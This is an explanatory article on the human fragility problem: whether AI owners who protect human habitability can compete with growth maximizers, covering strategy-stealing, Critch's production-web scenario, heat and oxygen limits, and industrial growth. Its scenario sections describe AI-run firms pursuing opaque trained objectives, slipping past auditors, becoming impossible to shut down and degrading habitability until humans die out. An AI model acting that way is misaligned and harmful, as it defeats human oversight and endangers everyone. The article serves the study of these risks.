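# Human physical fragility in competition between human-centered and machine-centered economies

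## What is the human fragility problem?

People can live without special equipment only within a narrow range of conditions, called *habitability*. They need air with enough oxygen and little poison, tolerable temperatures, drinking water, food, and some protection from disease. Factories, robots and data centres need much less. The human fragility problem is the worry that this difference could determine who wins a competition between owners of advanced AI.

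The competition is between human-centered owners and growth maximizers. Human-centered owners are people, firms or states whose AI must keep people alive and well while it gathers resources. Growth maximizers want only more resources or output and give no weight to human survival. Keeping people alive takes resources. If it takes a lot of them and the competition is long, growth maximizers could end up with nearly everything, including control over whether anyone else has breathable air.

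The fragility problem is a worry about AI that remains even if every AI faithfully does what its owner wants. It is less well known than the worry that AI will disobey the people who build it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem in 2019 as an exception to his argument that humans could keep unaligned AI from growing until it has everything. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and each group could gather influence the way the AI does. All 100 parties would then have the same resources and strategy, so none should expect to do better than the rest. Humans would keep about 99% of the influence over the future, at least on average.

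He took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each player picks an action and receives a share of the total, and some unknown fact about the world may affect the shares. Shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, their shares swap too. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is. With *k* = 100, this gives Christiano's 99%.

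In the proof, the majority splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition, and any players left over do as they like. Each team draws its actions, independently of the other teams, from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. By symmetry, every team has the same expected payoff as the opponents. With *k* equal parties, the opponents can expect at most 1/*k*. Because the teams act independently, the majority does not have to coordinate better than the minority, which matters if small groups find it easier to spy on large ones.

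The theorem protects only a majority. Taylor also constructed symmetric games in which any majority can take almost everything, so a minority has no general guarantee. Human-centered owners can therefore rely on the theorem only while they hold most of the resources. The majority must also know its opponents' strategy well enough to copy it. Taylor thought this was a serious difficulty, because what a player should do to gain resources depends on that player's position. The majority would need to copy the method by which the opponent turns its own situation into resources, and she left open how anyone would extract that method.

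Christiano called the missing premise the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI can copy it to similar effect. The copy may differ in its details, but the influence it brings must be flexible, because people do not yet know how they will want to use it in the long run. Without this premise, the theorem does not apply to the real world, because nothing else makes the human groups equal to their rival.

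### Fragility as an exception

Human fragility was the fourth of several ways Christiano listed in which the assumption could fail. An AI that does what a person wants has to keep that person alive, while a growth maximizer does not. An opponent can exploit this vulnerability.

A simplified example shows where Taylor's symmetry breaks. Suppose there are a hundred blocs of equal size, and each can make the air unbreathable everywhere. If all hundred were machine economies (sets of industries that can supply and enlarge themselves without human workers or customers), a bloc would gain almost nothing by doing this, since bad air would hurt none of them much. If all hundred depended on living people, any bloc that did it would also destroy itself. But if 99 depended on people and one were a machine economy, only the machine economy could do it and survive. The other 99 could copy the action but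 would gain nothing, because they need people who can breathe.

The cartoon describes a real asymmetry but exaggerates it, because a machine economy also has weak points in its power supply and chip factories, and people might become less fragile if someone could store them safely and revive them later. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned blog post, describes the asymmetry as the possibility that an AI system's power might rise if all humans were dead, while humanity's could not.

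The same post offers a partial answer. Humans may be unable to copy the act of killing everyone, but they might copy the kind of thinking that would produce such a plan and use it for something else. A human-centered owner with equally capable AI could use it for defence, for instance by identifying possible attacks and blocking them. This preserves the strategy-stealing assumption only if blocking an attack takes about as few resources as mounting one. Whether human fragility is an exception to the assumption therefore depends on a comparison that the bare argument doesn't make.

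### The production web

Human fragility can matter even if no opponent attacks anyone. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, told a story about this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), centred on a system he called the production web.

It begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software, and managers find that it can run their staff and even settle some quarrels. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and in some places replaces the chief executive.

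The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they come to trade mainly with one another. They include suppliers of materials, land, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Together they can run without input from any other company, which makes them a machine economy. One of them develops an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

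Up to this point most people are better off. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes antitrust law hard to apply, because it depends on harm to consumers and there is hardly any. The companies also switch from human-run banks, which are too slow for them, to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are well defended and everyone's basic needs depend on them. The companies now have no reason to please anyone, and people gradually run out of the things that they need but machines don't. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The story ends when people can no longer survive.

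Critch then retold the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organizations cover the Earth with factories after little more than a year. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce pushes in the same direction no matter who takes each step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

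Critch's story is thin evidence and is best read as a description of a mechanism whose strength is unknown. One reviewer of the post objected that a large part of the economy in it always seems to make the most efficient change available, whereas in reality big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The ending has a bigger gap, because Critch did not estimate how much industry it would take to exhaust the water or the oxygen, how long that would take, or what it would have cost to prevent.

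### By-product degradation and deliberate attack

The production web is an example of by-product degradation, which is unintended damage to habitability. Nobody sets out to kill people, but making things causes the damage, as burning coal causes smoke. Deliberate attack is damage that someone does to weaken or remove people. Critch's post also gives an example of this, a slow world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more autonomous robots to target the other side's citizens and leaders, until no one is left.

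Intent distinguishes an attack from by-product degradation. An owner who knows that a smelter is poisoning a river and does not care is still causing by-product degradation. If the same owner keeps the smelter running to harm rivals who live downstream, that is an attack, even though the damage to the river may be the same.

Preventing by-product damage and preventing deliberate attacks have different costs, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to the other. By-product damage grows with output, and preventing it usually takes some share of output. The polluter gains nothing from the pollution itself and has no reason to defeat a filter once someone has fitted it. There is also a long record of what filters and water treatment cost. An attacker, however, can go after the crops if a defender protects the water supply. The cost of safety then depends on how much the defender must spend to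 offset each unit of the attacker's spending, which could be small or ruinous whatever the size of the economy. An attack also uses the attacker's resources and invites retaliation, so even a growth maximizer would attack only if it expected to gain.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch described "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people, and humanity then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of these at once. He gave a 44% probability to this happening between 2030 and 2040, which was four fifths of the total probability he gave it, and he expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. These are one person's estimates, and because they combine pollution with war, they can't be used to work out how much of the danger better pollution control would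 remove.

A reader made a sharper objection under another posting of the essay, titled *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*. The reader argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably also make killing everyone easy and defence hard. Someone's deliberate or accidental use of it would then cause extinction long before slow industrial damage could, making the slow damage redundant as a cause. The objection seems right that the faster damage would come first if both kinds are possible, and adding their probabilities would count some of the same deaths twice. But the slow kind is still dangerous, because fear of retaliation might deter every attack for decades without stopping the damage from industry.

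### Why obedient AI does not settle it

Critch's story includes a failure that isn't part of the fragility problem. His companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from early training, so the machines no longer do what anybody asked. Much of the story would change if the AI were obedient. A company's AI could tell its owners that the drinking water was running out, and owners who wanted to live could order it to stop.

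In a 2024 essay, Critch names successionism, the acceptance of human replacement by machines, as one cause of industrial dehumanization, and loss of control over AI as another. A successionist owner might not order an AI to keep the economy livable for humans, so even a perfectly obedient AI could build one in which no one can live. Critch considers this danger slower than loss of control, which he thought would be the more likely explanation if all humans were dead by 2035.

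Owners can also be indifferent without having a philosophical reason. An owner may care only about one family or one country, and clean air for a household costs much less than clean air for a planet. A government at war may decide that protecting civilians can wait. Owners who do care may cut their spending on protection because a rival has done so, just as the stricter countries in Critch's story relax their rules to keep up. In each case, the AI follows its instructions and habitability still declines. Making the AI more obedient would not help, because the problem is what the owners want or the situation they are in.

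### What the answer depends on

Whether human-centered owners could compete depends on three quantities. The most obvious is the cost of protecting people, counted separately for by-product degradation and for deliberate attack. The relevant measure of this cost for the competition is the *handicap*, the fraction by which protecting people lowers an owner's growth rate below a growth maximizer's. Christiano and Critch have disagreed about whether the handicap would be big enough to matter.

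The handicap depends on who pays for the cleanup. If a law made all owners clean up after themselves, they would all grow more slowly and none would gain an advantage. But if human-centered owners had to clean up for everyone, their burden would grow as their share of the economy shrank. Suppose, for illustration, that cleanup costs 2% of all output. Human-centered owners would spend about 2% of their own output on it if they had 99% of the economy, 4% if they had half, and 20% if they had a tenth.

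The last quantity is how long the competition goes on. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two investment funds that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year, and the other triples it. After ten years the slower fund would hold less than 2% of their combined wealth. If it multiplied its money by 2.9 each year, it would still hold about 42%. Such a small difference in growth rates would take many more years to become decisive, and a treaty, a war or a shortage of resources might end the competition before then.

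## What do people need that machines do not?

The cost of protecting people depends on which of the conditions they need to survive fail first, and how quickly people die without them. The table gives rough limits for healthy adults, mostly from standard medical and workplace figures. For heat, it uses the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a well-ventilated thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb. This reading depends on both heat and humidity, and shows how far evaporation can cool a wet surface such as sweating skin.

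| Need | Rough limit | Margin today | Time to death past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | US workplace rules call air below 19.5% oxygen deficient; people faint at around 10% | Very large; ordinary air holds 20.9% | Minutes, below about 6% |
| Carbon dioxide | 5,000 parts per million over a working day | Large; outdoor air holds about 430 | Minutes, at around 100,000 |
| Heat | 31 to 35°C wet-bulb in humid air | 0 to 4°C in the worst places | Hours |
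| Drinking water | 2 to 3 litres a day | Large overall, small in dry regions | Days |
| Food | About 2,100 kilocalories a day | About 40% on average | About two months |
| Fine particles | 5 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a year | None for nearly everyone | Usually decades, days in extreme smog |
| Infection | No fixed level | Depends on the germ | Days to weeks |

### Water, food, dust and disease

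People drink very little of the world's fresh water. At three litres a day, eight billion people drink about 9 cubic kilometres a year, while farms, factories and towns withdraw about 4,000. Farms take roughly 70% of that, so a general water shortage would affect people mostly by causing a food shortage. Poisoned water is more urgent, because a town that loses its only safe supply has days to find another.

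Farms supply close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day. Waste and unequal distribution use up much of the apparent surplus, which is why some people still go hungry. An adult can live for about two months without food, and the world's grain stores hold several months of consumption. If harvests failed everywhere, people would have some time to respond, but probably less than a year before deaths became very common.

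Air low in fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, is the only need in the table with no margin, because about 99% of people already breathe air that fails the World Health Organization's guidelines. This pollution causes millions of early deaths a year, yet the population is still growing. London's smog of December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people within days, but most deaths from dirty air follow decades of exposure. An industry could therefore make the air much worse without threatening human survival. A human-centered owner who wants people to be well, and not only alive, has to start paying for cleaner air at much lower levels of pollution.

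Infection differs from the other dangers because germs multiply. A single case can start an epidemic, whereas the damage from smoke grows with the amount of fuel burned. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, and smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected. Neither disease would have affected a machine. The cost of defending people against germs is a separate question from the cost of clean air.

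### The oxygen calculation

A few figures are enough to check the oxygen example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 million billion tonnes, and oxygen makes up 23% of that mass, or 1.2 million billion tonnes. Fossil fuel use releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Burning pure carbon takes 32 tonnes of oxygen for every 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Oil and gas also contain hydrogen, which takes more oxygen and becomes water. Across all fuels, the oxygen consumed comes to about the same mass as the carbon dioxide released, so about 38 billion tonnes a year:

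38 billion ÷ 1.2 million billion ≈ 0.003% of the oxygen per year.

At this rate, oxygen would take about 2,000 years to fall from 20.9% of the air to the 19.5% minimum in US workplace rules. It would take about 16,000 years to fall by half, which would leave people with roughly as much oxygen per breath as residents of the highest Andean mining towns get now. Both estimates are too short because they ignore the oxygen that plants put back.

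Even a growing machine economy would run out of fuel before it used much of the oxygen. If fuel burning rose by 10% every year, the 2,000 years would shrink to fewer than 60, but only if there were enough fuel. Coal, oil and gas contain something like 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon on a high estimate. Burning all of it would use about 1.5% of the oxygen and leave air that was still 20.6% oxygen.

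Burning that much fuel would kill people through heat. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) cites an estimate that burning all available fossil fuel could cause 2.75 doublings of the carbon dioxide in the air by 2300. If the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is at the high end of the usual range, that would eventually bring 12°C of warming. Most of the places where people now live would then at times be too hot to survive outdoors, while the change in oxygen would still be too small to notice.

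Industry that runs on electricity doesn't need to burn anything. Deliberately removing oxygen from the air is also impractical as an attack. Rusting iron absorbs oxygen, but absorbing half the oxygen in the air would take about 1.4 million billion tonnes of iron, more than 700,000 years of steel production at today's rate. Iron is also made from ore that is already iron oxide, so making the metal would release as much oxygen as it later absorbed by rusting.

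Even if every plant stopped making oxygen, human breathing would take hundreds of thousands of years to use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people would starve long before then. Critch's mechanism does not depend on oxygen, and his other two examples, arable land and drinking water, are much better. Air can also become poisonous while it still has plenty of oxygen, so an argument about breathable air should focus on smoke and toxic gas.

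### How much heat people can stand

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it to the surroundings. Sherwood and Huber argued that physics limits how hot and humid those surroundings can be. The inside of the body stays near 37°C, and the skin must be at 35°C or less for heat to flow outward. Once the wet-bulb temperature passes 35°C, even soaking-wet skin in a strong wind cannot lose heat to the air.

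A 70-kilogram body that kept all of the 100 watts of heat it produces would warm by roughly 1.5°C an hour, rising from 37°C to 42°C, where heat becomes lethal, in about three to four hours. Waiting for evening would not help much, because in the humid heat waves that Sherwood and Huber examined, the wet-bulb temperature was typically only 2 to 3°C lower at night than by day.

The 35°C limit was a deduction that assumed a naked, resting person in the shade. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 11 men and 13 women aged 18 to 34. Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then sat in a climate chamber in a T-shirt and shorts and pedalled gently, at about the effort of everyday activity.

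The test had six versions, with eight or nine people in each. In three, the researchers held the air temperature at 36, 38 or 40°C and raised the humidity. In the other three, they held the amount of water vapour fixed and raised the temperature. The increases began after half an hour and continued in steps every five minutes until the person's core temperature, which had been steady, clearly began to climb.

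In humid air, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.55°C. In hot, dry air it happened between about 26 and 28°C, and no volunteer in any version reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. The volunteers' skin warmed past 35°C, which the theory had assumed it would not. In the dry tests, sweat evaporated freely, but people didn't sweat more than in the humid tests, and the hot air heated them faster than their sweat could cool them.

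The 31°C limit that Vecellio and colleagues measured is the point at which the body stops keeping up with the heat, not the point at which people die. They tested people from a mild climate in a chamber with little wind and no sun. In *How hot is too hot for people?*, Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025) compared both limits at 50% humidity. The body of a lightly dressed young adult stops keeping up when the air reaches 39.5°C, and that of someone aged 65 or over at 36.7°C. A model they reviewed puts the limit of survival over three to six hours at 43.3°C for young people and about 42.5°C for old people, if they sit still without clothes.

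That model, from *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, puts the wet-bulb survival limit for young adults between 25.8°C in dry air and 34.1°C in humid air. Other models set higher limits. *HomoTherm* compared four of them and found that three put the limit above 37°C if sweating was not the constraint, partly because a body that warms slightly can shed heat faster.

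*Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) provides some direct evidence close to the theoretical limit. Healthy young adults sat at wet-bulb temperatures of up to 35°C, with plenty to drink. Sessions at 34 and 35°C lasted between 2.8 and 8 hours. The researchers stopped any session in which core temperature reached 39°C, so the experiment does not show how much longer anyone would have lived. It does suggest that healthy people do not promptly collapse at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C.

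For the competition between owners, the lower limits matter more, because people have to live and work somewhere for years and some are old or ill. Sherwood and Huber found that the highest wet-bulb temperatures on Earth were about 30 to 31°C, the level at which the young volunteers could no longer keep cool. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* reports that weather stations have since recorded short episodes near or above 35°C in South Asia and the Persian Gulf. People also die well below any of these limits. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that wet-bulb temperatures stayed under 28°C in the deadly heat waves of 2003 in Europe and 2010 in Russia.

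People can cool their buildings, and *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* criticises the single 35°C threshold partly because it ignores such technology. Sherwood and Huber argued that air conditioning would be too expensive for billions of people, would not protect most livestock or outdoor workers, and would make power failures life-threatening. Rich owners of advanced AI might well solve the problem of expense, but people would still be vulnerable to power failures, as machines are.

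### What machines need

A computer chip can run with its surface at 80°C, so it can lose heat to air hot enough to kill a person, as long as a fan or pump keeps working. Machines don't eat or get infections, but they need a constant supply of electricity and a very long chain of factories to replace whatever breaks.

Chip plants are the most delicate part of that chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. An advanced chip takes about three months to make and goes through more than a thousand steps, in rooms whose air holds thousands of times fewer particles than city air. A large plant can use tens of thousands of cubic metres of water a day, much of it purified far beyond drinking-water standards. So a machine economy needs clean air and water too, but only inside certain buildings that can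 filter their own supply, while people need them wherever they live.

Brief disturbances can stop these plants for a long time:

- In June 2019, the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Western Digital made flash memory with a partner. The company estimated that it lost about six billion gigabytes of storage output.
- In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, which took more than a month to get back to normal.
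- In March 2021, one plating machine caught fire at a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan. Production took about three months to recover fully.

Data centres usually recover from extreme heat faster than people do. On 19 July 2022, when England passed 40°C for the first time, cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London. Both companies shut down equipment to prevent damage and had most services running again within about a day. The British health authorities estimated that heat killed about 2,800 people aged 65 or over in England that summer.

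Restarting helps only if the hardware or a copy of the data survives. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no backup elsewhere.

Parts also fail in normal use. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Software managed almost all of the restarts, but people still have to make and install replacements for dead processors.

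### Could machines be the more fragile side?

Christiano remarked that this dependence may make machines more fragile than people. He is right about today's machines. If everyone disappeared tonight, power stations would begin to shut down within hours or days. Most data centres keep enough backup diesel for a day or two. Some solar panels and dams would produce power for longer, but nobody would make another chip, and every AI system would stop once its last working hardware failed.

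If all machines stopped, it would be a catastrophe for people, because synthetic fertilizer alone helps feed about half of them. But some would survive. People lived without machines for most of their history, and they reproduce and heal using food and water, while no machine has lasted long without people.

A growth maximizer has a selfish reason to keep technicians, miners and chip engineers alive as long as its machines need them, which gives people more protection against by-product degradation than Critch's story might suggest. The maximizer has less reason to care about anyone else, and it could protect a few million workers while ruining the air for billions of other people.

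The fragility of machines gives human-centered owners only limited protection against attack. If a growth maximizer attacks them, they can strike back at its machines, and the threat of this might deter it. But human-centered owners also need chips and electricity to compete, so they have all the weak points of machines as well as those of living bodies. If both sides lost their chip plants, the people might outlive their opponent's machines, but being able to protect the people from attack would be much better.

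The comparison changes if a machine economy can maintain itself, because its other sites could then rebuild one that burned down. Someone can copy an AI system or a factory's designs to a thousand places, and a spare robot can sit in a vault for years without using any power. Nobody can restore a dead person from a backup, or switch a person off during a famine and on again afterwards.

Machines that maintain themselves would still be vulnerable. Copies share the same flaws, so one fault can hit all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Restarting an entire power grid is difficult even for experienced engineers. Robots stored in a vault are no use without energy and working factories outside it.

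Long supply chains can survive the loss of major suppliers, however. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian firms that supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon stopped production. Chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. A machine economy with several suppliers for everything could presumably do the same.

Nobody has built an economy that runs without people or shown how small one could be. In the production web story, Critch assumes that the whole chip supply chain can run without them. Some people expect advanced AI to quickly produce machines that repair themselves better than any organism does. That may happen, but it is only a prediction so far, and the failures at Yokkaichi and Naka suggest how much such machines would have to handle. Until they can, a growth maximizer that made the Earth uninhabitable would also lose the people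 it needs to repair its machines.

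## How far can industry grow on Earth before people cannot live there?

A machine economy that could repair itself could keep growing after it stopped needing people. Nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat, whether it ran a furnace, a robot or a computer. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. This limits how much energy industry can use on Earth while people still live there, even if filters keep all its smoke out of the air.

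### The waste-heat limit

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) starts from the world's energy use in 2022, about 180,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, which is tiny compared with the 240 or so watts per square metre of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much as waste heat adds.

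If energy use grew sixtyfold, waste heat would reach 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of the absorbed sunlight. The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth can radiate 1% more by getting about a quarter of 1% warmer. Its surface averages 288 kelvin (15°C), which gives:

288 × ¼ × (2.4 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.7°C.

The formula leaves out changes that amplify the warming. Air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour traps heat. Snow and ice also melt, exposing darker ground or sea that absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists' usual central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, including these feedbacks. At that ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 2°C of warming, on top of what greenhouse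 gases cause.

That figure is calculated as if a watt of waste heat caused the same warming as a watt trapped by greenhouse gases, which is only roughly true. Balbi and Lingam compared their no-feedback formula with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat in those regions, the formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Because wind carries heat out of a region, this comparison can't determine the global figure.

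| Energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming, with feedbacks | Time at 3% growth | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.04 | 0.03°C | – | – |
| 10 times today's | 0.4 | 0.3°C | 80 years | 3 years |
| 60 times | 2.4 | 2°C | 140 years | 6 years |
| 360 times | 14 | 12°C | 200 years | 8½ years |

The bottom row shows the warming at which Sherwood and Huber expected most inhabited places to become too hot at times. It extrapolates in a straight line, which is crude for so large a change. This warming is only two and a half doublings above 2°C, which most people could probably live with.

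The oceans would delay the warming, because they take decades to warm up and much longer to warm all the way down. If energy use doubled every year, industry could pass the limit well before thermometers showed it. One advantage of waste heat over carbon dioxide is that it stops when the machines stop.

More efficient machines would not help much. Even if industry produced a tenth as much waste heat for the same output, total waste heat would be back to its original level after output doubled a little over three times.

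Data centres are far below this scale. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is 55 gigawatts on average, or 0.3% of the world's energy use. Their heat comes to about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and would have to double more than fourteen times to reach 2.4. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, but they do not estimate the Earth's limit. Data centres' energy use would have to double about every three years for their heat alone to reach 2.4 watts per square metre within 40 years.

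### How fast could industry double?

World energy use has recently grown by less than 3% a year. At that pace, waste heat is a problem for the 22nd century or later, and it becomes urgent only if automation makes industry grow much faster.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, described how AI could speed up industrial growth. Davidson and Hadshar expected AI systems to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Once robots could do the physical work, robots and factories might copy themselves about once a year using roughly today's technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. Some readers thought this was too cautious. One asked why the fastest-reproducing organisms should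 set a limit on how fast engineered machines can copy themselves, and another argued that the paper underestimated how much the best workers outperform average ones.

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, then replaced human labour in the model with robots and computing. He calculated that the modelled economy would double about once a year if it reinvested all its output, and every 20 months if it reinvested half.

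Growth could be faster if producers changed their methods. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. In this scenario, automated producers do without offices and other things that only human workers need, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revive old methods that used more labour and less equipment.

Growth would be slower at first because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and double again in another two. If four more doublings followed, each taking one or two years, sixtyfold growth would take ten to fourteen years instead of six.

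These estimates face several objections:

- **Computer chips.** A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that chipmaking is so complex that even huge spending might not expand it quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that he had not studied them in detail. The long recoveries at Naka and Austin suggest that the reader had a point.
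- **Customers.** Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. This is a good objection to forecasts about an economy that serves consumers. A growth maximizer doesn't need customers, though, and an arms race can absorb any amount of output.
- **Past mobilisations.** Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that sudden demand, as in the Second World War or for drones in Ukraine, made production grow only 1.4 to 2.2 times faster in the most comparable cases. But people ran those factories, and Binder's model is about factories without them.
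- **Physics.** *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth altogether. On the figures above, they would allow about six doublings first.

Someone who shared a Forethought podcast about Binder's work objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This is the hardest objection to answer. Binder's calculation assumes full automation, and nobody knows when or whether that will happen. Yearly doubling is best read as a speed that automated industry could physically reach, not as a forecast.

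Binder's figures also imply that owners who protect the climate would grow more slowly than owners who don't. He estimates that an automated economy without fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double, at today's production costs. After six years, an owner who doubled every year would have grown 64-fold, compared with eightfold for one who doubled every two years. If all fossil fuel use doubled yearly for those six years, it would release about 950 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice what people have released from fossil fuels so far.

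Owners who use clean energy probably wouldn't keep this handicap for long, because better solar panels could remove it. With today's panels, power generation is the slowest part of an electric economy to reproduce. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a panel more like plastic sheeting, built to last one year instead of twenty-five. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line included, a system of these panels would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Binder thinks such systems could double in ten days to a month, after allowing for factories and transport. However, nobody makes these panels at scale, and a catalyst that the batteries need has been tested for only hundreds of hours.

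### Energy against food

Industry can also use more energy before reaching the heat limit if that energy comes from solar power. Coal and uranium release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, whereas a solar panel mainly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels still add some heat because they are usually darker than the surface they cover.

Suppose a sunny site receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and solar panels turn 40 watts of it into electricity. If the panels reflect 10% of the light and the farmland beneath them would have reflected 20%, they absorb an extra 20 watts. That is half a watt of new heat for each watt of electricity, compared with about three watts for a nuclear power station. Panels on bright desert sand, which reflects about 35%, would add more than one watt of heat for each watt of electricity.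 Panels at sea would add almost nothing, because water is already dark.

The drawback of solar power is the land it needs. At 40 watts per square metre, panels supplying today's energy use would cover 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Supplying sixty times as much energy would take 30 million square kilometres, a fifth of all land. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, including 16 million for crops. After five doublings of energy use, panels would need as much land as all the world's crops. Real solar farms would need more because they leave gaps between the rows.

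People could lose farmland long before land became scarce overall. A hectare of solar panels would produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth around $100,000 at three cents per kilowatt-hour. The same hectare might grow $1,000 worth of wheat. Electricity would become cheaper as panels spread, but a buyer who wanted a particular valley for its ports and power lines could still easily outbid the farmers there. Food would then cost more, and people who had lost their jobs might not be able to afford it.

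A human-centered owner could preserve cropland with little loss of growth. Crops cover about 11% of the land, so an economy that ran entirely on land-based solar power would give up about a ninth of its potential energy by leaving that land to farming. This one-time loss would not permanently lower the growth rate. If the economy doubled every year, the loss would set it back by about two months.

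Owners could also put solar panels at sea. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, pointed out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Floating panels could collect some of that light without displacing farms, though they would shade the life below.

### Moving industry into space

Shulman thought that heat would limit industry on Earth even with unlimited nuclear power, and that owners could avoid this limit by leaving Earth. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much sunlight and room to shed heat. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, and that expanding into space could increase it about another billionfold. The estimate for Earth measures how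 much sunlight there is to collect, not how much industry people could live beside.

AI 2040, a scenario about the arrival of advanced AI, depicts this move going well. By 2036, robots work in industrial zones with huge strip mines, some people live in large new towers, and the other 99% of the world is a preserve that looks much as it did in 2025. Most industry is moving into space. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical essay, asks who would arrange all this. It argues that old buildings and nature reserves need constant maintenance, that some residents would refuse to leave the industrial zones, and that a market might preserve only the places where rich people live. It also objects that moving industry into space has drawbacks that the scenario overlooks.

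The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with an industrial explosion on Earth. Solar panels covering 1% of the land, with no room left for mines or factories, would supply 60 terawatts, three times today's energy use. A fast-growing economy would exceed that after its energy use doubled twice. The scenario therefore depends on nuclear power, panels at sea or a very early move into space.

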